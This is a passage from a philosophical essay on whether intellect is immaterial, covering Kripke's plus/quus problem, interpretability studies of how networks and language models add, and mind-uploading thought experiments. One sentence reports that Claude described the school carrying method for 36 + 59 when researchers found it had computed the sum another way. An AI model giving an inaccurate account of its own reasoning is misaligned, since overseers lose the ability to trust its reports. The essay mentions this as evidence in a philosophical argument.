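Kripke also considered the reply that meaning plus is a basic mental state that we can't explain in terms of anything else. He called this reply "desperate" and the state "completely mysterious". It would be a finite state in a finite mind, yet it would have to cover every sum. He also saw nothing to stop someone from interpreting it as meaning quus. He could say the same about an immaterial state, since an immaterial intellect has also done only finitely many sums.

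Feser answers with a scholastic distinction between signs that have a nature apart from what they are about and signs that don't. Smoke is a sign of fire, but it is also a cloud of particles, which we can describe without mentioning fire. Similarly, the word "fire" is also a shape on paper. Concepts, he says, are signs of the second kind. We can ask what a word means, but it makes no sense to ask whether the concept of addition might have been about quaddition. He argues that some signs must be like this, because otherwise we would have to explain every sign by another sign, without end.

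This shows that Ross needs a state about which the sceptic's question can't arise. It also explains why Feser thinks a brain state can't be one, since a neuroscientist could describe it completely without saying what it was about. But a doctor could also describe every cell in a woman's body without mentioning that she is a grandmother. Facts about her family make her one, and nothing immaterial is involved. Perhaps facts about a brain state's causes, use and history make it a thought about addition. Feser thinks no such facts could be enough, but he bases this on Kripke's survey of the candidates, which Millikan and Lewis dispute.

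Feser admits that the nature of meaning may remain mysterious on his view. He says this is better than the incoherence of denying that we mean anything. That is a good answer to Kripke's sceptic, but not to a materialist who agrees that we mean things and wants to explain how.

### Hilda

Oerter later made a different objection, using an imagined woman called Hilda who can add. The physical facts about her fit both plus and quus, just as a calculator's do. So if the argument shows that calculators don't add, Oerter said, it also shows that Hilda doesn't.

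Feser replies to Oerter that this begs the question. The argument shows that *purely physical* things don't add. It applies to Hilda only if she is purely physical, which Ross denies. Ross starts from the premise that she does add, which Oerter accepts, and concludes that she isn't purely physical.

Feser is right about the logic, but Oerter's example raises the question of how anyone could tell that Hilda adds and the calculator doesn't. On Ross's view, neither their answers nor what happens inside them can ever settle this. The argument that it is incoherent to deny that we add is convincing when I apply it to myself, because I would be the one making the denial, but I can't use it to show that Hilda adds. A language model can also print the sentence "I cannot coherently deny that I add", and Ross wouldn't accept that as evidence that it adds.

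In a related objection from 2014, Dillard argued that Ross leaves a gap between thinking and behaviour that would prevent us from knowing what anyone else is thinking. Feser replies that every theory of mind, including Dillard's, faces the problem of other minds. This is fair, but the problem matters more for Feser's argument because he also needs the premise that machines are purely physical. He says both sides accept that premise, and they do, but a materialist accepts it because nothing about machines suggests otherwise, and would say the same about Hilda's brain.

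### How trained networks add

Kripke said that to find out whether a calculator is adding, we have to ask whoever programmed it. But nobody programs a method of adding into a trained neural network, so researchers have to look inside it to find one.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published a study of a small network they had trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network trained on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After much more training, it also got nearly all the others right.

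The researchers found that the network represented each number as an angle on a circle. To add 80 to 50, for example, you turn 50 steps round the circle and then another 80. The total of 130 steps is one full turn of 113 plus 17 more, so the answer is 17. The network used trigonometric formulas to calculate the combined angle. It did this on several circles at once, with steps of different sizes, so that wrong answers close to the right one on one circle were far from it on another. Removing the activity that encoded these circles ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did not.

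Another study from 2023, by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, found that some networks solve the same problem by using the point halfway between the two positions on the circle, instead of combining the two turns. You couldn't discover this difference from a list of the networks' answers.

Language models seem to use some of the same methods. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three models represent numbers on a kind of spiral. One part of the pattern increases steadily with the size of the number, and other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. When they replaced the models' internal activity with an artificial spiral, the models could still use it to add. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1-8B 98 per cent.

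In the 2024 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic in a less tidy way, using individual units that respond to simple patterns. One unit, for example, becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Each unit makes some answers more likely, and together they usually select the right one. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", or a collection of rules of thumb.

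Anthropic's researchers traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They built a simplified copy of the model, with parts that were easier to interpret, and checked their findings by altering the original model's activity. One pathway estimated that the answer was near 92. Another computed that the answer ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95. The researchers said that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

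These studies concern models that answer at once. A model that writes out its working column by column can use the ordinary school method.

### Why Ross would be unmoved

Knowing the mechanism answers part of the sceptic's question. If a network treated numbers above 57 differently, researchers could look for the parts responsible. In clock arithmetic with 113 hours, they can also test every pair of numbers, which would reveal any quus-like exception.

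Adding badly is different from doing something else. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit isn't using the method children learn, and when it makes a mistake it hasn't forgotten to carry. Ross says that estimating isn't adding, but he says the same of following a routine, and people follow routines too. An unsigned blog post, *On the Indeterminacy of the Physical* (2015), points out that anyone who does long addition relies on 55 memorised sums of single digits and a procedure for carrying. Ross would reply that people who add understand what they are doing, and that this understanding is what he means by "adding".

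The networks wouldn't change Ross's mind, because he says a physical process remains indeterminate however minutely we "describe its innermost mechanisms". In his view, the angles in Nanda's network are patterns of electrical activity that stand for numbers only because researchers read them that way. Testing every pair of numbers wouldn't persuade him either, because he thinks a function is more than all its results. If neuroscientists found the same circles in human brains, he could call them the physical medium of thought rather than the thought itself. So no discovery about how a network or a brain adds could refute or support his argument.

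Ross relies instead on our certainty that we add. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had worked out 36 + 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but they had found that it used a different method. People too can be right that they are adding and wrong about how they do it, so this doesn't refute Ross. But he also claims that no physical process could be what we are doing when we add, and that doesn't follow from our certainty that we are adding.

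## Uploading: a brain copied into a computer

An upload would copy everything that Ross could call the medium of thought. Suppose Nora, a logic teacher with a fatal illness, asks engineers to upload her. They cut her preserved brain into very thin slices, map every nerve cell and connection, and run the model on a computer with a camera, a microphone and a loudspeaker. The machine greets her sister by a childhood nickname and continues an argument about Descartes that Nora had left unfinished.

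Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, follows Chalmers in calling this procedure destructive uploading. A non-destructive version would scan Nora and leave her brain intact. In gradual uploading, tiny machines would replace her nerve cells one at a time. The kinds of dualism differ on whether the voice belongs to a thinking being, and whether that being is Nora. For now, this report assumes that the machine talks just as she would have, although some dualists have reason to doubt even that.

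### What the scan leaves out

A substance dualist will say that the scan missed Nora's soul because it recorded only physical things. But the machine might still have a soul, because something other than the engineers could provide it. Turing argued that anyone who believes in an all-powerful God should accept that God could give even an elephant a soul. He expected God to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs, and he thought the case of machines was similar. An emulation would meet this condition better than any elephant, because it copies the organisation of a brain that has already served a soul.

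Turing's reply shows only that God could give souls to machines. A believer can accept this and still think that he gives them only to human beings. *God, souls, and Turing* defends the theological objection as much less feeble than Turing and most later readers have supposed. But a believer who takes this line needs some reason, from scripture or elsewhere, to think that God would refuse to give the emulation a soul, since the soul's immateriality doesn't provide one.

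Some substance dualists think souls can arise without God intervening each time. William Hasker, an American philosopher, holds that a brain produces a soul once it is sufficiently complex and well organised. A computer with the same organisation might produce one too, unless living tissue is also needed. Even if it did, the new soul would not obviously be Nora's.

### Swinburne's divided brain

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne thinks that being Nora consists in having Nora's soul. Swinburne (2009), in *Substance Dualism*, argues for this with an imaginary operation. Surgeons divide a patient's brain and transplant each half into a different empty skull, adding whatever parts are missing from the brain of the patient's identical twin. Two people wake up, and both claim to be the patient. The argument then runs like this:

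1. They can't both be the patient, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they now lead separate lives.
2. So the patient is the one with the left half, or the one with the right half, or neither.
3. There must be a fact about which, since whether somebody survives an operation can't be a matter of definition.
4. Someone who knew what had happened to every atom, and knew everything that both people thought and felt, still wouldn't know which it was.
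5. So the fact concerns something else, a non-physical part that goes with one half, with the other, or with neither.

The argument would work equally well for any creature with experiences, including one that had no general concepts, so it is not about intellect. If it succeeds, it shows that each of us has an immaterial part, but not that reasoning makes that part immaterial.

Many philosophers reject step 3. Derek Parfit thought that what matters is whether some later person has your memories and character because you had them, and that this comes in degrees. Swinburne replies that a hospital patient hopes to wake up, not merely to have a successor who remembers being her. In a later version, a mad surgeon tells Alexandra that he will kill one of the two people who result from the operation, and lets her choose which. Swinburne thinks there is surely a truth about whether she will survive.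 Hasker, who also believes in souls, calls this "persuasion, not argument".

Others reject the move to step 5. Swinburne needs it to be possible that the person with the left half is the patient, and also possible that she isn't, with all the physical facts the same. Olson (2018) argues in *Swinburne’s brain transplants* that Swinburne has not established such claims and that his method can't establish them. A physicalist can say that the physical facts determine whether she is the patient, so one of the two possibilities isn't real, even though we can describe it without contradicting ourselves. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could likewise describe water that contained no hydrogen without contradicting themselves, although such water is impossible.

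Swinburne (2021), in *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?*, answers that "I" is not like "water". People used "water" without knowing what water essentially was, but he thinks that anyone who uses "I" knows what it takes to be the person they are referring to. That is hard to accept, because although people can pick themselves out without knowing any biology, picking something out takes much less knowledge than knowing what it could survive.

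Surgeons have divided brains, though without transplanting the halves. To treat severe epilepsy, they used to cut the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Brown describes an experiment in which a blindfolded patient holds a pen in one hand and a pipe in the other. Afterwards the patient picks out a pencil with the first hand to go with the pen, and a lighter with the second to go with the pipe, so the patient has recognised both objects. But the patient can't tell whether the two objects were of the same kind unless the same hand holds both.

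Brown thinks substance dualists can't convincingly explain what happens when surgery separates a patient's hemispheres. If the patient has one soul, it seems to have experiences that it can't bring together. If there are two, the surgery created one of them, and rejoining the hemispheres would eliminate one. Such patients also behave like one person outside the laboratory, which counts against there being two souls. A dualist can reply that a soul depends on the brain for its information, so a divided brain gives it divided information. This explains why the patient can't compare the pen and the pipe, but not how one soul can feel each of them without feeling them together. Physicalists also find it hard to count the minds here, but they can say that there is no exact number. Swinburne has to give one because he holds that souls can't be divided.

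### Whose soul is in the machine?

Brown points out that anyone who accepts Swinburne's argument should be doubtful about uploading. If someone can have half your brain and not be you, then a computer that contains none of it can also fail to be you, even if it has your childhood memories.

Brown supports this with a further story, in which technicians reassemble the slices of Nora's brain, atom by atom, after her upload, and she wakes up. If her soul went into the computer, it has now either come back or stayed there. If it came back, Brown thinks, she should remember her time in the computer, yet her rebuilt brain contains no trace of it. If it stayed, the woman in the hospital bed has a new soul and is wrong about who she is. He concludes that a substance dualist does best to deny that the soul ever moved.

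This is less of a dilemma than Brown thinks. Most substance dualists accept that memory depends on the brain, so a soul that returned to a brain without certain memories might simply lack them. Swinburne also accepts that people could be wrong about who they are after an operation, writing that "Humans are not omniscient." The story does show how little a substance dualist could find out, since neither Nora's sister, nor the machine, nor the woman in the bed could check.

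Swinburne's later work contains a more serious problem for the hopeful dualist. He thinks there might be a law of nature by which every foetus gets a soul at a certain stage of development. But laws deal with the properties of things, and two souls can be distinct without differing in any property, so no law could determine which soul a foetus gets, or even make some souls more likely than others. Physicists can calculate the chance that a particle will land in a certain region of a screen because positions lie on a scale. Souls don't, so any particular soul would have only an infinitesimal chance of being the one a foetus gets. Swinburne believes that God chooses which soul each foetus gets.

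The same reasoning applies to emulations. If a law gave a soul to anything organised like a human brain, the machine would have a soul, but unless God intervened, it would almost certainly not be Nora's. The soul would belong to a new person who sincerely believed she was Nora.

Gradual replacement might work better, since Nora's soul would already be there and would only have to stay. Swinburne describes a patient whose surgeons replace first one diseased hemisphere and then the other, using parts from an identical twin. He says the patient could survive the destruction of every original part, though nobody could be sure that she had. His replacement parts are living tissue, but his argument that no particular matter is essential doesn't depend on that.

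### Chalmers's laws and the silicon brain

Property dualism doesn't posit a soul that uploading could leave behind. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that no physical description of a brain logically guarantees that it has experiences, which is why he thinks we can coherently imagine a zombie. But he thinks zombies can't occur in our universe, because it has basic laws linking physical organisation to experience. Under these laws, he argues, any two systems whose organisation matches at a fine enough level have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. If he is right, an emulation that reproduced Nora's organisation at that level would be conscious by law of nature, just as anything with mass has gravity.

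To show that organisation is what matters, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips. Each chip takes the same inputs and sends the same outputs as the neuron it replaces, so the person's behaviour never changes. After roughly 86 billion replacements, she has a silicon brain. If she no longer has experiences, they must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually during the replacements.

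If her experiences disappeared suddenly, then replacing a single neuron took her from full experience to none. If they faded, then at some stage she looked at a tomato, experienced only a faint pink, and sincerely said that she saw bright red. She wasn't confused or inattentive, and she reasoned as well as ever. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone like that could be so badly wrong about her own experience.

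Chalmers also considers whether the silicon brain might have different experiences from the original. He imagines that the surgeons leave the patient's neurons for vision in place next to the chips and install a switch between them. If the chips produced blue where the neurons produced red, the tomato would change color for her each time someone flipped the switch. Yet she would notice nothing, because the rest of her brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers finds it implausible that she could miss such a change, so he concludes that her experience would almost certainly stay the same.

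In Searle's version of such an operation, the patient's sight fails as the chips go in. She tries to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice say calmly that she sees a red object. Chalmers objects that her horror would be a new thought, and nothing in the organisation of her brain has changed to account for it. This is a good objection to Searle, who thinks that brain processes cause all our thoughts. It has less force against a substance dualist, who can say that the horror is in the soul.

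Mark Gubrud, a physicist who writes about new technologies, objects to an earlier version of the story by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Moravec argues that the patient would feel no difference at any stage, so she would still be there at the end. Gubrud replies that someone killed by a nearby bomb, faster than a nerve signal can travel, feels no difference either. This shows that failing to notice one's death does not prove survival. But the patient goes on describing tomatoes, whereas the bomb's victim feels no difference because she no longer feels anything.

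Brown raises a different doubt, about Chalmers's starting point. If experience is something over and above the physical facts, no one would have expected a physical system to have it. A property dualist is therefore in a weak position to dismiss fading or flashing experiences as too strange. Swinburne similarly sees nothing absurd in identity depending on one last neuron, since physicists have found that tiny causes can have enormous effects.

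Chalmers's argument is about experience, but we can ask the same question about intellect. Suppose Nora can add, in Ross's demanding sense, and that nothing wholly physical can. Ross can't say that her ability fades during the operation, because on his view nobody can partly add. So either a single chip ends her ability, perhaps between one line of a proof and the next, and she only simulates adding from then on, or she can still add at the end. Ross could accept either answer. But if she keeps the ability, someone with a human-made brain can have an immaterial intellect, and if she loses it, neither she nor anyone else could tell when.

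The thought experiment assumes that a chip can do exactly what a neuron does. If an immaterial intellect affects when neurons fire, a chip that responds only to physical signals will sometimes fail to fire when the neuron would have, and Nora's behaviour will change. An interactionist, someone who thinks mind and body act on each other, can therefore reject this assumption.

### A form has nowhere to go

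Hylomorphists reject the idea that a soul could be transferred at all. They hold that the soul is the form of a living body, so it can no more be moved into a computer than an axe's sharpness can be moved into a drawing of the axe. On their view, a brain scan describes in detail how a person's matter was arranged, but a computer that uses this description still has the form of a computer and isn't alive.

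Aquinas's version is harder to apply because he thought the soul survives the body's death, so one could ask why God shouldn't join Nora's surviving soul to the machine. Aquinas would probably answer that the soul could at most operate the machine from outside, just as he thought angels could move bodies without being alive in them.

Aquinas's view leaves room for gradually replacing the brain with chips. The matter in a living body changes all the time as it eats and breathes, and a person with an artificial hip is still a person. Aquinas also held that the intellect has no bodily organ and needs the brain mainly to supply it with images from the senses. If chips supplied those images inside a body that was still alive, it isn't clear why the soul should leave. A hylomorphist could reply that a body without a living brain is no longer a living human body. Either way, copying the chips' contents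 to another computer would not move the soul there.

The Catholic Church has drawn on this tradition in recent statements about technology, including *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a comparison of human intelligence with AI issued jointly by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and a second Vatican department. Like the classical argument, paragraph 13 starts from the power of abstraction that sets people apart from animals. But *Antiqua et Nova* does not argue that this power is infinite and that machines are finite. Paragraph 16 treats the human being as essentially embodied, with spirit and matter forming one nature, and the note stresses that people exist in relationship with one another and with God. It says that AI can simulate some aspects of reasoning but has only a fraction of the mind's capacities. Paragraph 35 concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an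 artificial form of it.

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026) addresses the hopes behind uploading more directly. Paragraph 14 describes transhumanism as a movement that seeks individual immortality through technology, and calls this presumption naive and arrogant. The reason it gives is human finitude. According to paragraph 13, human beings are the only creatures on earth who know that they are finite. They can try to escape into "a fictitious infinity", or live with the tension and hope for fulfilment as a gift. This is almost the reverse of an argument from unlimited intellect, because it treats the infinite as something people long for and God gives, rather than a power they already have. Paragraph 2 adds that being a person is itself a gift, received within a community.

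These reasons support the view that a disembodied program would lack much of what makes up a human life. They support more weakly the view that no upload could ever have an intellect, because engineers could give the emulation a robot body, and Nora's sister could keep visiting it. To exclude that case, the Church would need to add that a robot's body isn't alive and that only a living body can have a rational soul.

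Swinburne, a Christian but not a Thomist, criticises the underlying theory. Aquinas has to say that after death there is something that has properties, acts, and is acted on, but is not a substance. Swinburne thinks a form that can do all this is much more like a substance than like an ordinary form. If he is right, a Christian who believes that the soul survives death can't also object to uploading by saying that there is no separable thing to move. The better objection would be that engineers have no means of moving the soul.

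### How an emulation could count against dualism

So far the machine has talked exactly as Nora would have, but we would not expect this if her intellect is immaterial and acts on her brain. Swinburne holds that his decision to stop working often causes him to close his books. If so, the decision must cause something in his brain that physical causes alone would not have produced. The emulation calculates what each cell does from physical causes alone, so it would leave out the decision's effect.

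An immaterialist about intellect can predict where a brain emulation would fail. It should blink, recognise faces and want food, because Aquinas attributes these to the body, but it should break down when it tries to follow a proof. This is a better prediction than Descartes's or Adler's because the engineers only have to copy a brain, so the result doesn't depend on how well they can design a mind.

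Most physicalists expect no breakdown, because they accept causal closure, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The modern form of Elisabeth's objection rests on this principle. Physiologists have traced nerve signals to charged atoms moving through cell membranes and have never needed a force that physicists don't recognise. If closure holds, Nora's neurons would have moved her lips as they did whether or not an immaterial intellect was involved.

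Dualists can answer that nobody has followed every event in a thinking human brain. Most of the detailed evidence comes from single cells, slices of tissue and animals, where a dualist who thinks only the intellect is immaterial would expect physical causes to explain everything. That is a fair point, but a human nerve cell works in much the same way as a mouse's, and dualists haven't said which cells the intellect acts on or what scientists should see when it does.

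Another reply is that the intellect might influence chance events in the brain without breaking any physical law. When a signal arrives at a connection between two nerve cells, whether the first cell releases its chemical is partly random. Suppose that ten connections each release their chemical half the time, and that Nora speaks only if all ten do so together. By chance, this would happen about once in 1,024 attempts. If it happens whenever she decides to speak, the probabilities physics gives are wrong, and scientists could in principle discover this. If this and every other combination happen only as often as physics predicts, an emulation that used random numbers would speak as sensibly as she does, and the intellect's influence would make no difference.

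In *Mind, Brain, and Free Will* (2013), Swinburne also counters that to find out that conscious events never cause bodily ones, scientists would have to rely on people's reports of their conscious events. But a report is good evidence of a thought only if the thought helped to cause it. This is a strong argument against anyone who says that thoughts cause nothing. It doesn't affect physicalists who identify thoughts with brain processes, because on their view thoughts do cause the reports.

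Dualists who accept closure avoid any conflict with physics, but the consequences are hard to accept. Chalmers must allow that his zombie twin, which has no consciousness, would write the same books about consciousness. The consequences are even harder to accept for an immaterialist about intellect. If Nora's brain would have written out the proof anyway, her understanding of the proof plays no part in her writing it down. By the same reasoning, Ross would have written the same chapter, word for word, if he had understood nothing.

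Hylomorphists often dislike this way of putting the question, because they think of the soul as what makes the atoms a living, thinking human being, not as one more thing that pushes atoms about. Even so, if a neuron in a thinking person sometimes does something we would not expect from the physics of its surroundings, the emulation should fail. Otherwise, it should talk like Nora.

Suppose the upload did talk like Nora and did logic as well as she had. An interactionist might adopt Turing's suggestion and say that a soul had joined the machine. But engineers can record every step a digital computer takes and check that each followed from the program and the step before. If they all did, a soul could be present but could not be doing anything. The interactionist would then have to explain why Nora's brain needed the help of an immaterial intellect when the computer performed just as well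 without it.

### From worms to people

Nobody can run this test yet. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Brown notes that computer models of its nervous system can produce movement but fall far short of reproducing everything a worm does. In 2023 researchers mapped the brain of a fruit-fly larva, which has 3,016 nerve cells and 548,000 connections. A map of an adult fly's brain followed in 2024, with about 139,000 cells and 50 million connections.

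Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the adult map into a working model. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting cells, activity spread to the cells that make a fly extend its feeding tube. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions, which is impressive because the researchers worked mostly from the wiring. But they treated every nerve cell as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Real cells differ from one another, respond to chemicals that spread through the brain, and change as the fly learns.

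The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides brain emulation into mapping connections, recording the activity of living cells and building models from both. Mapping isn't enough, because a map doesn't show how strongly one cell affects another or how that changes from day to day. A human brain also has more than 600,000 times as many nerve cells as a fly's.

Even a perfect emulation of a fly's brain would not test the dualists' claims. No follower of Aquinas thinks that flies grasp universals, and Swinburne thinks it improbable that invertebrates are conscious or have souls, so both can expect the emulation to behave like a fly. A mouse emulation would test Swinburne's view, since he has no such doubts about mammals, but only a human emulation would test Aquinas's claim about intellect.

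A failure would also be hard to interpret at first. If the machine produced nonsense, the obvious explanation would be that the engineers had left out some physical detail. The dualist's case would become strong only if emulations could do everything a dog can do but kept failing at logic, however much detail the engineers added. A success would be easier to interpret, as Adler said of his own test.

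### Who is the dualist?

Some critics think the *believers* in uploading are the dualists. Gubrud quotes Moravec's claim that at the end of the operation "your mind has been removed from the brain and transferred to a machine." Moravec says that a person is essentially a pattern and a process, and "the rest is mere jelly". The American inventor Ray Kurzweil also identifies people with a pattern of matter and energy. Gubrud argues that "pattern", "process" and "essence" are new names for the soul, because each stands for something that carries a person's identity and can leave the body. Without such a thing, he thinks, uploading merely copies someone and destroys the original. He cites the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who makes the same charge although he would love to be uploaded himself.

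Like Searle's charge against strong AI, this one is fair as a criticism of talk about "removing" and "transferring" minds, but less fair as a criticism of the idea that a person is a pattern. A materialist can hold that Nora is a pattern, as a knot or a symphony is, without believing that anything leaves her head. It is harder to say whether a person can be "the same" in the way a symphony is when two orchestras play it.

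Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, argues that the copy isn't Nora. Two editions of *Ulysses* contain the same novel, so if a mind were like a novel, an exact copy of Nora's mind would be her mind. But a novel needs a reader, and two people reading the same page and thinking exactly the same thoughts are still two people. Hauskeller infers that a mind likewise needs a self, and that copying the mind doesn't copy the self.

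Hauskeller's example is convincing, but his explanation is open to the charge Gubrud makes against Moravec. Hauskeller says the two readers are distinct, and not simply because they have different bodies. If neither their bodies nor their thoughts make them two, it is hard to see what does, unless it is something like a soul. Gubrud avoids this problem by saying that a person is a single living body, continuous from birth to death, and that there is no deeper fact.

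Suppose the engineers run Nora's scan on two computers. The two copies can't both be Nora, by Swinburne's first step, and neither has a better claim than the other. This is a problem for materialists as well as dualists. Brown's solution is that a later person is Nora if she is sufficiently like Nora and continuous with her, and nobody else has an equal or better claim. An upload would therefore be Nora only if there were no second copy. Swinburne's objection to views of this kind is that what happens to one person can't change who somebody else is. A materialist can reply that there were two runs of one pattern, and that there is nothing more to find out. But anyone who insists that exactly one of the machines is Nora, even though they match in every physical and mental respect, believes in something very like a soul.
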